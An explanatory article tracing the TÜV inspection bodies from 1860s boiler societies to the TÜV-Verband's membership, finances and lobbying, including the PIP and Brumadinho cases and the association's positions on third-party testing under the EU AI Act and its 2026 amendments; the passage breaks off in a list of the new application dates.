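# The TÜV-Verband: history, members and its move into AI policy

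## From boiler inspection to a national association

The TÜV-Verband is the Berlin association that represents Germany's TÜV companies but is not itself a testing company. TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. The companies' history begins with steam boilers, and most Germans now know them from the regular inspection of their cars. They also inspect lifts, machines and medical devices. The association takes part in debates on artificial intelligence because it wants independent bodies to test risky AI systems in much the same way.

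### The Mannheim explosion and the boiler societies

Steam boilers powered the factories, breweries and locomotives of nineteenth-century Germany, but a crack, a jammed valve or too little water could make one burst. TÜV NORD's company history, *From DÜV to TÜV* (2016), reports more than 200 explosions and nearly 200 deaths in the German Empire between 1877 and 1890.

On 28 January 1865 a boiler exploded at the brewery Zum Großen Mayerhof in Mannheim, the largest industrial centre in the Grand Duchy of Baden. The blast killed the boiler attendant and seriously injured four other men. Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, written for a history trail in the region, traces the accident to a crack in the boiler's hull, which led to a water shortage and then rising pressure. *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV* (2015) adds poor maintenance as a cause. An inspector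 could have found the crack in time, but Baden had no inspectors. Prussia had required official approval of boilers since 1831, and its officials had inspected them regularly since 1856. Baden was more liberal and left boiler safety to the owners.

According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*, the owners took the idea of voluntary, regular inspection from England. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* recounts how a long series of boiler disasters in Britain led to government inquiries and frequent calls for action, but never to regular inspection by the state. On 6 January 1866, 22 Baden entrepreneurs met in Mannheim and founded a "society for the supervision and insurance of steam boilers". Its articles provided for both tasks. The combination made sense because an insurer has a financial reason to find cracks.

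Membership was voluntary, and few owners joined at first. It grew only in 1868, about two years after the society's founding, when the Baden trade ministry issued a decree calling on all boiler operators to join. The society could then afford an engineer, Carl Isambert, aged 29, who started work on 13 October 1868 and set off on a tour of Baden's boilers a few days later. He found design faults, safety valves wedged shut, and owners and staff who did not know how to run their boilers safely. Isambert taught as well as inspected. On the second tour he had far fewer complaints, and a year later he told the society's general meeting that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding. Some owners, he reported, awaited him "like a sick person awaits a doctor". He was describing his own work to the people who paid for it, but other regions found his account persuasive.

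Boiler operators in Hamburg founded a society in 1869, and Munich followed in April 1870. On 31 October 1872, textile manufacturers in Elberfeld and Barmen, now part of Wuppertal, set up the first one in the Rhineland, from which TÜV Rheinland descends. RWTÜV's *The Profile* names a society founded in Siegen the same year as one of its group's roots. Hanover had a society by 1873. People called these societies DÜV, short for *Dampfkessel-Überwachungsverein*, "steam boiler inspection association". By 1900 there were 28 of them, and their 273 engineers oversaw 89,000 boilers, about 326 each.

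### How the state came to accept private inspection

Under the arrangement that grew out of these societies, a boiler owner joined the regional association and paid for inspection. The association sent one of its engineers to examine the boiler, and the state accepted the engineer's finding instead of sending its own inspector. DW's *150 years of keeping Germans safe* dates the decisive exemption to 1871, after which member firms could avoid government inspection. Avoiding an official visit was therefore one reason to join. In Baden, a law of January 1874 required boiler owners to admit experts for official inspection, supply the workers and equipment for it, and bear the cost. An owner who had to pay for an inspection anyway might well prefer one by his own association.

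Around 1900 the German states began to withdraw from direct supervision and transfer their own inspection duties to the associations. According to *Meile der Innovationen*, the states saved money and the companies kept state authority out of their works. The title of Ina vom Feld's study of Prussian boiler law from 1831 to 1914, listed in the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *Recht in der Industriellen Revolution*, refers to the states' benefit as *Staatsentlastung*, "relief of the state". Engineers gained a profession with public standing. For years they also had wide discretion, because Germany had no binding standards for boilers and each expert decided what counted as safe. Principles for testing materials were agreed only in 1881, and guidelines for calculating the strength of boiler bodies followed three years later. Lundgreen (1980), writing on German technical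 associations, treats safety control as a compromise between the public concern that officials guarded, the technical solutions that engineers offered and the employers' demand for reasonable profits.

Third-party testing today means testing by a body independent of both the maker and the user of a product. The boiler associations would not quite have met that definition, since they belonged to the users. But the association as a whole paid the engineer's salary, so no single owner could dismiss him over an unwelcome report. This protects against pressure from one member, but much less against a preference that all members share, such as for cheap inspections.

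The associations' successors cite accident figures as proof that the system worked. TÜV Rheinland gives 18 explosions among 60,000 boilers in Germany in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later, a fall from three explosions a year per 10,000 boilers to one. It is hard to say how much of this fall the inspectors caused, because new rules on materials and construction arrived in the same two decades, and boilermakers' steel, riveting and welding were also improving. The national totals also combine boilers under private and official inspection. If the associations oversaw 89,000 of roughly 140,000 boilers at the turn of the century, more than a third were outside their care, and comparing the two groups would be far more informative than the overall trend. The figures show that risk fell steeply while private inspection was in use and the number of boilers more than doubled, but not that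 private inspectors did better than Prussia's officials would have done.

### Lifts, electrical plant and cars

Once the states had travelling engineers they did not have to pay, they gave them more to inspect. The engineers first took on electrical installations, along with electric lifts and mountain railways. RWTÜV credits the associations with helping electricity spread, arguing that testing and certification made new inventions fit for wide and safe use. The engineers later took on pressure vessels, power plants and fuel tanks, and eventually escalators, fairground rides and wind turbines.

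Car inspection developed in much the same way. In September 1906 Baden ordered anyone putting a motor vehicle on the road to notify the district office and attach a report by an officially recognised expert. The government gave the job of inspecting the vehicles to the Mannheim boiler society. The society had no car experts, so it sent twelve of its boiler engineers to the carmaker Benz & Cie. for training. In 1910 it opened a department for inspecting vehicles and their drivers.

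Repeat inspections of cars became compulsory in 1938 under new road traffic licensing regulations, but many owners ignored them, even after the law set a two-year interval in 1951. Competent inspectors had been available for decades, but the authorities had no way to notice owners who stayed away. Compliance came in 1961, half a century after such inspectors became available, with a sticker on the rear number plate that shows the month and year of the next inspection. Germany had 4.2 million cars by then. The sticker let any police officer see who was late, and late owners paid a fine.

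### Central control, and a new association in 1949

The name TÜV dates from the Nazi period. According to TÜV Rheinland, the regime put the boiler associations under centralised state control in 1936 and renamed them *Technische Überwachungsvereine*; TÜV Rheinland's own forerunner became TÜV Köln. TÜV NORD and Meile der Innovationen both date the change to 1938, and RWTÜV says TÜV Essen was formed through several mergers that year. A reorganisation that began in 1936 and reached the last regions in 1938 would fit all four accounts, though none describes one. Only TÜV Rheinland mentions the regime's role. State control ended the self-government of the previous seventy years, in which owners had run the inspectorate and the state had relied on it.

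After the war the associations governed themselves again, under the supervision of the occupying powers. A file in Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *Technical Supervisory Union* contains one TÜV's application to the American military government in Berlin, made between March and July 1947, with statutes and staff details.

The joint association came two years later. The best evidence for its dates is AWADO's *Bericht über die freiwillige Abschlussprüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2025* (2026), the auditor's report on the TÜV-Verband's accounts, which gives 1949 as the founding year and 3 March 1949 as the date of the original statutes. The associations had already founded a German federation of boiler inspection associations in 1873. Deutsches Museum's *Sammlung von Unterlagen deutscher Revisionsvereine durch den Polytechnischen Verein*, an archive folder covering 1886 to 1905,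 contains the federation's statutes and the minutes of a meeting of its joint commissions in Hamburg in 1886. The older federation did similar work for the same societies, so it is fair to call it a predecessor. It is unclear whether the 1949 association is also its legal successor, and when the older federation ceased to exist.

The association's statutes give it two jobs. It supports its members' testing, certification and training work, partly by organising the exchange of experience between the TÜV companies and other testing organisations. It also represents their common interests to politicians, ministries, industry and the public, and drafts positions on laws, technical rules and standards. The second job became more important as the members' old privileges shrank. Germany opened the periodic inspection of cars, which had belonged to the regional TÜV, to other authorised bodies, and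 an ordinance of 2002 did the same for boilers, lifts and other installations that require inspection. The regional associations moved much of their business into companies, as TÜV Rheinland and RWTÜV did in 1993. These companies compete with one another but still share an interest in how much inspection the law requires.

For most of this time the association was called VdTÜV, for *Verband der TÜV*. Its public record does not give the date it moved to Berlin. The auditor's report lists Berlin as its seat and a Berlin court as its place of registration, but does not say since when. An undated entry in *Members*, a membership list of the European Transport Safety Council, lists VdTÜV with offices in Berlin and Brussels, so the association had a Berlin office before it changed its name.

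The association resolved on 5 May 2021 to call itself TÜV-Verband, and the register of associations recorded the new statutes on 27 September 2021. AWADO describes the amendments as adjustments to the new name and related editorial changes, and gives no reason for the choice. Four days before the entry, a headline in BigData-Insider's *Verband der TÜV e.V. Maurice Shahd* already used the new name, reporting that the "TÜV-Verband" was demanding improvements to the regulation of AI. The association has been listed in the German parliament's register of lobbyists since 6 January 2022, and Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024) classes it as a trade association.

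### The terms of product testing

The association's arguments about AI depend on a few terms from European product law. A pressure cooker, which is a small steam boiler, can illustrate them.

Before a pressure cooker goes on sale, someone has to establish that it is safe, for example that the valve releases steam at the right pressure and that the lid stays locked until the pressure has dropped. *Conformity assessment* is the procedure that shows whether a product meets its legal or technical requirements. In *self-assessment*, the manufacturer runs the tests, compiles the documents and declares the result on its own authority. Third-party testing is done by a laboratory with no stake in making or using the product. A manufacturer may choose it because customers trust the resulting label. For some products, EU law requires the manufacturer to use a *notified body*, a testing organisation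 that an EU member state has designated for this work. Several TÜV companies are notified bodies for products including medical devices.

Notified bodies also need checking, and much of that falls to accreditation bodies, which confirm that a testing organisation is competent for a given task. An international standard, ISO/IEC 17011, requires accreditation bodies to demonstrate competence, impartiality and consistent work. Delays in accreditation can delay the notified bodies that depend on it. TÜV-Verband's June 2026 position paper, *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt*, argues that accreditation has to be ready by the day a new EU law starts to apply.

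*Market surveillance* begins once the cooker is in the shops. A public authority takes one off the shelf, checks the valve and the paperwork, and can order the manufacturer to fix or withdraw the product. Authorities work by sampling and following up complaints, so they check only a fraction of what is on sale and often find a dangerous product after somebody has bought it. Self-assessment depends heavily on market surveillance, because no outsider has examined the cooker before then.

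The inspections that made the TÜV name famous don't exactly fit any of these terms. Isambert examined boilers that were already running, and a car inspector examines cars that are already on the road. The owner pays, and the inspection recurs for as long as the machine is in use. When a notified body examines a new product, the manufacturer pays and needs a favourable result before it can sell the product.

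## Members, leadership and money

The TÜV-Verband has a small staff but represents very large organisations. In 2025 it had an average of 35.5 employees besides its managing director, while its largest member group employed more than 30,000 people.

### Who belongs

According to AWADO, the association had 15 members in three classes at the end of 2025. The full members are all TÜV bodies. The two industrial members are chemical companies, which run the kind of plant that TÜV engineers inspect.

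| Member | Class | Fee for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD AG, TÜV SÜD e.V. and TÜV Hessen | Full (three members) | €1,248,494 |
| TÜV NORD AG | Full | €1,030,774 |
| TÜV Rheinland AG | Full | €984,036 |
| TÜV Saarland e.V. | Full | €129,001 |
| TÜV Thüringen e.V. | Full | €128,740 |
| BASF | Industrial | €59,703 |
| Evonik | Industrial | €42,986 |
| TÜV Austria | Associate | €80,000 |
| SVTI, the Swiss inspection association | Associate | €21,000 |
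| Technical inspection office of the German armed forces | Associate | €21,000 |
| Boehringer Ingelheim's plant inspection unit | Associate | €4,200 |
| TÜV AI.Lab | Associate | €4,200 |
| RWTÜV | Associate since 17 December 2025 | None |

Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags TÜV-Verband e.V* (2026) gives 14 members for June 2026, one fewer, and does not name them.

TÜV Hessen is a full member, but its fee is included in the TÜV SÜD group's. TÜV SÜD holds the majority of TÜV Hessen's shares, and the state of Hesse holds the rest. TÜV Hessen also follows TÜV SÜD's code of conduct. TÜV Austria has been an associate member since 2012. It pays a lower fee than TÜV Saarland or TÜV Thüringen, although it has more than 3,000 employees in over 30 countries, according to TÜV AUSTRIA's *About us*.

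TÜV SÜD is the largest group. Its *Geschäftsbericht 2025* reports revenue of €3,639 million and 30,526 employees at the end of the year. Revenue had grown 36 percent since 2021, but the operating margin had fallen from 8.4 to 5.9 percent. TÜV Rheinland has annual revenue of more than €2 billion and over 20,000 employees. TÜV NORD has revenue well above €1 billion and reports a workforce of 17,500 in its Lobbyregister entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags TÜV NORD AG* (2026).

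The other TÜV groups are far smaller. TÜV Hessen had nearly 1,350 employees and almost €172 million in revenue in 2023. According to TÜV Saarland's *Confidence in strong hands*, its subsidiary for vehicle inspections and driving tests works with TÜV Rheinland on technical standards. TÜV Thüringen pays almost exactly the same fee as TÜV Saarland. An old, undated ETSC entry put the combined turnover of five TÜV groups at around €5 billion, and TÜV SÜD's revenue alone is now nearly three quarters of that.

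### One brand, several owners

None of the three big groups trades on a stock exchange. Their ownership traces back to registered associations that succeeded the old boiler societies. One association owns all of TÜV Rheinland AG, an association and a foundation own TÜV SÜD AG, and several regional bodies, including RWTÜV, own TÜV NORD AG. Unlike listed testing companies, the groups therefore have no outside investors who can press for dividends. They still seek profit, and TÜV SÜD's board, for example, puts profitable growth in its core markets at the centre of its strategy up to 2030.

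*Our members*, a page by the TÜV Trademark Association (*TÜV Markenverbund*), lists seven co-owners of the name TÜV: TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Austria, TÜV Hessen, TÜV Thüringen and TÜV Saarland. The name has had trademark protection since 1979. When the regional monopolies ended in the 1990s, some of the organisations merged. Those that remained kept their regional names, which no longer limit where they operate. The trademark association describes all seven as independent competitors, which seems inconsistent with TÜV Hessen being part of the TÜV SÜD group.

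Many Germans think the TÜV companies are state institutions, which the trademark association calls a unique commendation for businesses that sell neutral safety tests. Few customers distinguish between TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD, so when one company fails, the others that share the name are also harmed. The companies also have a common interest in legally required inspections, which gives them a reason to share a lobby.

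### Who decides

The members' assembly approves the accounts and the budget, sets the fees and chooses the auditor. Between assemblies the presidium steers the association's policy. It can make decisions with as few as two members present, by a majority of the votes cast.

The chair passes between the heads of the large member companies. Dirk Stenkamp of TÜV NORD held it early in the decade, and Johannes Bußmann, then chief executive of TÜV SÜD, held it in 2023. AWADO names Michael Fübi of TÜV Rheinland as chair for 2025, with Bußmann and Stenkamp as deputies. Volker Höhnisch of TÜV Thüringen also had a seat. Bußmann left TÜV SÜD that year, and TÜV SÜD (2026) announced that his successor, Patrick Vollmer, took office on 2 February 2026. The Lobbyregister entry published on 11 February still listed Fübi as chair. By 6 August, Stenkamp was chair again, with Fübi and Vollmer as deputies.

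Managing director Joachim Bühler provides continuity in the leadership and sits on the presidium as its executive member. Before joining the TÜV association in the late 2010s, he was a senior manager at Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, so he knew technology policy from the perspective of companies that might have to undergo testing. He signs the accounts, represents the association in public and is one of its registered lobbyists. The chair and deputies each run a testing company, so much of the daily policy work probably falls to him.

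### Fees, pensions and a deficit

Membership fees brought in €3.75 million in 2025, 53 percent of the €7.05 million the association earned from its regular activities. The TÜV SÜD group, TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland paid 87 percent of those fees. TÜV SÜD's fees come to about 34 cents for every €1,000 of group revenue.

Most of the remaining income came from services. The association collected €1.13 million in levies for joint work such as events and studies, and spent the same amount on it. It earned €843,000 from technical rules and €576,000 from selling test specifications. Non-members also contributed, including DEKRA, a large rival of the TÜV companies in car inspection, which paid €109,930 towards the exchange of experience between testing organisations.

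The year ended with a deficit of €452,050, after one of €513,111 in 2024. AWADO mainly blames the refurbishment of the Berlin office and lower income from services. The association's equity fell to €528,037, and another deficit of this size would nearly use it up. The association still has about €2 million on deposit, so cash is not short, and the refurbishment is finished. The assembly has also agreed to raise full members' fees by 2.5 percent in each year from 2026 to 2028.

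Pensions are the association's largest liability. It has set aside €8.9 million for them, against total assets of €10.3 million. In 2025 it paid €1.13 million in pensions, of which an insurance fund covered €818,000.

### What the lobbying costs

The association spent between €1.12 and €1.13 million on lobbying in 2025, about a seventh of its operating expenses, and employed the equivalent of 6.33 full-time staff for the work, according to its register entry. In 2024 it spent €1.10 to €1.11 million and employed the equivalent of 5.92. The latest entry lists 25 lobbyists and 64 regulatory projects, including rules for medical devices and self-driving cars. The association also pays €170,300 a year to the BDI, the federation of German industry, many of whose members make products that TÜV companies test.

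The large members also lobby independently. TÜV NORD reports spending €630,001 to €640,000 on lobbying in 2025, but only 1.5 posts. TÜV SÜD reports €390,001 to €400,000 and six posts, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags TÜV SÜD AG* (2026). TÜV Rheinland reports €300,001 to €310,000 and no posts. Its only registered lobbyist is Fübi, who lobbies mostly on behalf of associations, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags TÜV Rheinland AG* (2026). Together the three companies spent €1.32 to 1.35 million, somewhat more than their association. The combined total for the companies and the association is nearly €2.5 million, but this may count some money twice, because the companies' figures could include part of their association fees.

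Much of this effort goes into opening markets. An EU directive requires large companies to have their sustainability reports audited, and all three groups want Germany to let testing companies do this work alongside accountants. TÜV NORD also wants independent testers to act as notified bodies in defence procurement. TÜV Rheinland stresses the contribution of third-party testing under the EU AI Act. The association lobbied the parties negotiating a new federal coalition in 2025 on behalf of independent testing organisations, according to Lobbyregister's *Interessenvertretung im Rahmen der Koalitionsverhandlungen im Sinne unabhängiger Prüforganisationen* (2026).

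### Who pays the tester

Critics of this system can point to two conflicts of interest. A manufacturer chooses and pays the company that tests its product, so a strict tester risks losing a customer. The testers' association also asks lawmakers for rules that create more testing. Its statutes commit it both to representing its members' interests and to serving the common good selflessly. These aims can coincide, but the association has an incentive to assume they do even when they don't.

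Public safety and members' commercial interests are hard to separate in one of the TÜV-Verband's smaller demands. The association wants to add cybersecurity to the 18 specialist fields that German rules define for experts who help authorities check plants with major accident hazards. It also wants to admit cybersecurity experts without specific knowledge of the plants and to allow a 36-month transition period, because it fears that stricter rules would leave too few experts. Chemical plants need protection from hackers, and a shortage of experts would delay it. But the change would also create a new service and make it easier for members to staff it.

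The first objection to third-party testing has a good answer when the alternative is self-assessment, because a manufacturer that tests its own product has an even stronger interest in a favourable result and no separate reputation as a tester to lose. State inspectors would avoid both problems, but taxpayers would have to fund them, a cost the German states were glad to shed around 1900. The answer is weaker when the independent test adds little beyond a trusted name, and two disasters suggest how that can happen.

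### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, had approved PIP's quality system, the documented procedures the company was supposed to follow to make every implant to the approved design. This approval allowed PIP to sell the implants across the EU. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It did not test finished implants or examine the purchasing records. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court in Marseille sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

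Courts have disagreed about the tester's share of the blame. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, a German patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the wrong silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. It left liability to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim that June. In February 2020 the German court held in another case that a notified body can owe patients damages if it neglects its duties, and sent the case back to Nuremberg. The Paris court of appeal found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

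TÜV Rheinland replies that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it. Mas admitted the deception, saying he had his staff hide evidence before the visits, but they had time to do so because the visits were announced. The case can be explained without assuming that TÜV Rheinland knowingly spared a paying customer, because a tester that earns the same fee for a routine visit as for a suspicious one has little reason to look further than the law demands.

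### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a mining-waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable in 2018, under a system in which the mine operator hired the outside engineers who made the declaration.

The pressure from a paying client is much clearer in this case. In an email that investigators later released, an engineer at the subsidiary predicted that Vale would push the team to sign even if the dam failed the assessment. Brazilian prosecutors accuse employees of both companies of concealing the danger. In January 2020 they charged 16 people with homicide, including five from TÜV SÜD, and the case later moved to the federal courts. Victims' relatives and the municipality also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, and the regional court there held its first hearing in September 2021.

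TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and maintains that the declaration complied with Brazilian rules. In 2025, a special committee on the dam failure met five times, advised by independent engineers and lawyers, and reported on the proceedings and official investigations at every supervisory board meeting. The charges do not prove guilt, but the email is strong evidence that engineers felt the pressure critics describe, regardless of how the courts rule on the signature.

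### Safeguards

The association's main answer to such failures is that the testers are themselves supervised. It considers accreditation one of the foundations of the EU's product rules. State authorities also designate notified bodies, monitor them and can withdraw the designation. Testers also risk having to pay damages, although the PIP litigation shows that this process can be slow and depends heavily on the country where a patient sues. Insurers then cover part of the cost.

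Under the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit, at least once every five years, to each manufacturer whose quality system they supervise, and must test samples. This rule puts the most specific lesson from PIP into law and closes the gap that PIP exploited. It would not have helped at Brumadinho, where European product law did not apply and the alleged problem was what engineers did with a result they already had.

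Under all of these measures, customers still pay the companies that inspect them. The regional monopolies that ended in the 1990s limited one danger of this arrangement, because an owner who disliked a strict inspector could not switch to another TÜV. With competition, owners can. A public authority could remove that choice by assigning the tester and collecting the fee itself, while leaving the technical work to private companies.

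## How AI became a question of product testing

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and modelled its draft on EU product law. Providers of risky AI systems would have to meet fixed requirements, complete a conformity assessment and attach a CE mark, much as lift makers do. The TÜV companies already sold tests of that kind. In its later evidence, their association cites AI position papers going back to August 2021.

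The TÜV-Verband then made a fuller argument in its *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022), written evidence for a hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee on 26 September 2022. The committee had asked, among other things, how reliable a provider's assessment of its own high-risk system could be, and the association considered such self-assessment insufficient.

### The argument in four steps

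1. AI is entering products and services in which an error can injure people or harm their property, privacy or other protected interests.
2. European law already requires independent tests for comparable products. The association named medical devices, lifts and, under a cybersecurity law then in draft, connected products.
3. Users cannot judge an AI system themselves. A patient cannot tell from a diagnosis what data the developers used, and the association added that even manufacturers often lack the skill or equipment for a full test.
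4. The law should therefore require a notified body to examine every high-risk AI system before it goes on sale.

The second step is the weak point because European law has never required independent tests for all dangerous products, so the precedent supports them only for some. EU law requires a notified body for lifts and many medical devices, but the makers of most toys and machines assess their own products. The association itself pointed out that an AI toy would escape the draft's high-risk rules for this reason.

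The association also argued that a notified body has no conflict of interest over the result because it neither makes nor uses the system, but this argument leaves out the fee that the provider pays the body.

### What the association asked for

The association thought the draft's risk classes were too narrow. Under the draft, AI in a physical product would count as high-risk only if the product already needed third-party testing. The association wanted lawmakers to reassess the older product laws, because adding AI can make a harmless product dangerous. It also wanted them to assess combinations of AI systems as a whole, since several low-risk systems can interact badly.

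By the summer of 2023 the European Parliament had proposed letting providers of listed software opt out of the high-risk class by notifying an authority. The TÜV-Verband called this a back door in its *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023), written for the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. The association doubted that authorities could examine the notifications within the planned three months, and suggested that the Commission define the critical uses more precisely instead.

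In both years, the TÜV-Verband called for independent testing by a notified body for every high-risk system, including those in public services. The 2023 paper added that testers would need broad access to source code and to training and validation data. It also proposed that certificates expire after four years, because AI systems keep changing, and that small firms get financial help with the costs.

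General-purpose models do not appear in the 2022 evidence, which predates ChatGPT by two months. In 2023 the association asked for basic duties for every provider of a foundation model, a general model that other companies build on, and full high-risk duties for the most dangerous ones. It also wanted notified bodies to test any models that lawmakers judged highly critical. Parliament preferred to have providers evaluate their own models because it thought outside testers lacked the expertise. The TÜV-Verband conceded that nobody yet had comprehensive tools for testing such models, but replied that this limited the providers' own evaluations just as much.

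### How the AI Act answered

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It sets the same core requirements for all high-risk systems, covering risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Who checks compliance depends on the kind of system.

Software that searches lung scans for tumours informs a diagnosis, so it generally needs a notified body under the EU's medical device regulation, and the AI Act therefore classes it as high-risk. The notified body examines the clinical evidence and the quality system, as it would for any such device, and checks the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure. It can inspect the training data, for example to see whether the scans came from a single hospital or a single type of scanner. If the result is favourable, the manufacturer signs one declaration of conformity for both laws.

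Software that ranks job applicants is not part of such a product, but it is still high-risk because Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses, includes recruitment. The provider checks its own quality system, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements and confirms that it developed the software as documented. It then signs the declaration and enters the system in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the software before an employer uses it. A market surveillance authority may examine it later, for example if a rejected applicant complains.

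Providers can assess their own systems in seven of the eight fields that Annex III covers. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes face recognition, a notified body must assess the system unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards, the European technical standards that the Commission has recognised for the purpose.

Whether the Act requires a notified body depends mostly on whether an older law already did. A missed tumour is usually worse than a lost job, but severity does not explain why self-assessment is also enough for the AI in Annex III that controls the supply of water, gas and electricity.

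The association therefore lost on its main demand, though it did better on procedure.

| Demand | Answer in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| A notified body for every high-risk system | No. Providers assess most software on the Annex III list themselves |
| No opt-out from the high-risk class | No. A provider may document that its system poses no significant risk |
| A duty to reassess older product laws | No. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product already needs third-party testing |
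| A new assessment after a substantial change | Yes, except for changes to a learning system that the provider set out in advance |
| Certificates that expire after four years | Yes for Annex III systems, but five years for AI in products |
| Broad access to data and source code | In part. Notified bodies can see the data they need, but the trained model only as a last resort |
| Direct rules for general-purpose models | Yes |
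| Notified-body tests of the most critical models | No. Their providers evaluate them under the Commission's supervision |

It is hard to credit the association's lobbying for the successes, because the Commission or Parliament had already proposed most of these points.

### The case against more third-party testing

Much of the work in an assessment is the same regardless of the provider's size, and a start-up earns nothing from a product while it waits for a certificate. The KI Bundesverband, Germany's AI industry association, considers even the existing rules too heavy. Its *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) complains of disproportionate burdens on start-ups and smaller companies. The TÜV-Verband answers such concerns by calling for public funding for small firms and arguing that clear rules help them. Subsidies would cover the cost of an assessment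 but would not shorten the wait. In 2022, the Bundestag committee had confronted the TÜV-Verband with a survey by the digital industry association Bitkom, in which 49 percent of companies called legal uncertainty an obstacle to using AI. The TÜV-Verband expected the Act to reduce that uncertainty, particularly for small firms.

A rule that forbids sale without a certificate can keep safe products off the market for a long time if too few notified bodies can issue one. In 2023, for example, the EU had to extend the deadlines of its medical device regulation, partly because notified bodies could not process applications in time. The association wants authorities to designate testers early, and its register entry, TÜV-Verband's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), lists workable designation procedures and a rapid build-up of testing capacity among its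 aims. These aims are sensible, but the association's own proposal would send all recruitment, credit-scoring and education software on the Annex III list to the same bodies, which would then need far more capacity than the Act now requires.

Testers also need standards to test against. European standards for high-risk AI were not ready in time, which was one of the reasons for postponing the rules, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The association's point about foundation models applies here as well, since a provider without standards cannot assess itself reliably either. But a provider that assesses itself can make a judgement and start selling, while one that needs a notified body has to wait until the tester is confident enough to sign.

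Software also changes in ways that a lift does not. If a provider retrains a model every month, the certificate soon describes a version that nobody uses any more. The association wants certificates to expire and systems to be reassessed after each substantial change. In 2022 it objected when the Czech presidency of the Council proposed to delete the duty to reassess, and the final Act kept it. It is hard to decide which changes count as substantial. A low threshold would keep providers in permanent assessment, while a high one would allow a series of small updates to alter a system considerably without a new assessment.

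Discrimination is the hardest case for a safety test. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for technical jobs, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women have the required qualification. Software that picks exactly the qualified people makes no errors, but it shortlists men at twice the rate of women. Software that shortlists both groups at the same rate must turn down qualified men or accept unqualified women. A tester can measure both outcomes but needs a political or legal decision on which is fair, whereas an engineer testing a lift brake already has an agreed limit.

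The TÜV-Verband replied in 2022 that an independent body should examine data sets and algorithms for discrimination. It admitted that lawmakers and standards bodies still had to turn ethical principles into usable tests. An outside examiner could catch crude failures, such as a system that marks down applicants for attending a women's college. That is a good reason to have someone other than the provider examine the software, but a weaker reason to require a certificate before it can be sold.

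### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The KI Bundesverband welcomed the proposal as a necessary correction but objected to letting a Commission decision trigger the high-risk rules. It argued that companies could not plan around a start date set this way, and the final law has fixed dates instead.

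A proposal to stop applying the Act directly to whole groups of products caused a sharper dispute. Annex I of the Act lists the EU's product laws in two sections. Products in Section A, such as machines, medical devices and radio equipment, must meet the AI Act's requirements and those of their own law. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, lawmakers have to write AI requirements into the sector's own rules. Industry wanted to move Section A into Section B, which opponents called a "sector exit".

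At the end of April 2026, the electrical and digital industry association ZVEI argued in *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* that makers of industrial robots face laborious double testing under two sets of rules. A robot maker already has to show that its machine will not crush anyone, whether a conventional program or a neural network controls the arm. On this view, a second law adds paperwork and possible contradictions but little safety.

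The TÜV-Verband and eight other organisations had already opposed the move in an open letter of 11 March, *Offener Brief* (2026). They wrote that most product laws, including those for toys, radio equipment and pressure equipment, have no specific AI requirements, so a transfer would leave a gap until lawmakers had rewritten each one. Even the rules for machines and medical devices neglect data governance and robustness. The signatories expected a patchwork of standards and more bureaucracy. TÜV AI.Lab published its *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Produktgesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) two weeks later, covering individual product laws down to the regulation on gas appliances. In April, the TÜV-Verband again warned against weakening the Act.

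Three of the nine signatories, the TÜV-Verband, TÜV AI.Lab and DEKRA, come from the testing industry. AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions, and the Open Knowledge Foundation also signed, so concern about the exit extended beyond companies that would lose business. In the letter, the signatories accepted that some simplification made sense and proposed guidelines on how the AI Act and the product laws fit together. KAN (2026), the German commission that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, instead supported checking the AI quality system within the product's existing conformity assessment. This would reduce duplicate tests without removing the requirements.

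Negotiators for Parliament and Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026) reported that it relaxed and postponed some duties for industry and added a ban on AI applications for making sexualised deepfakes. Medical devices stayed fully under the AI Act. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the original high-risk rules would have applied.

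The Slovenian regulator lists the new dates in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*:

- Since 2 December 2026, the new prohibitions have applied. Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video must also meet the Act's transparency duties for systems already on the market before August 2026.
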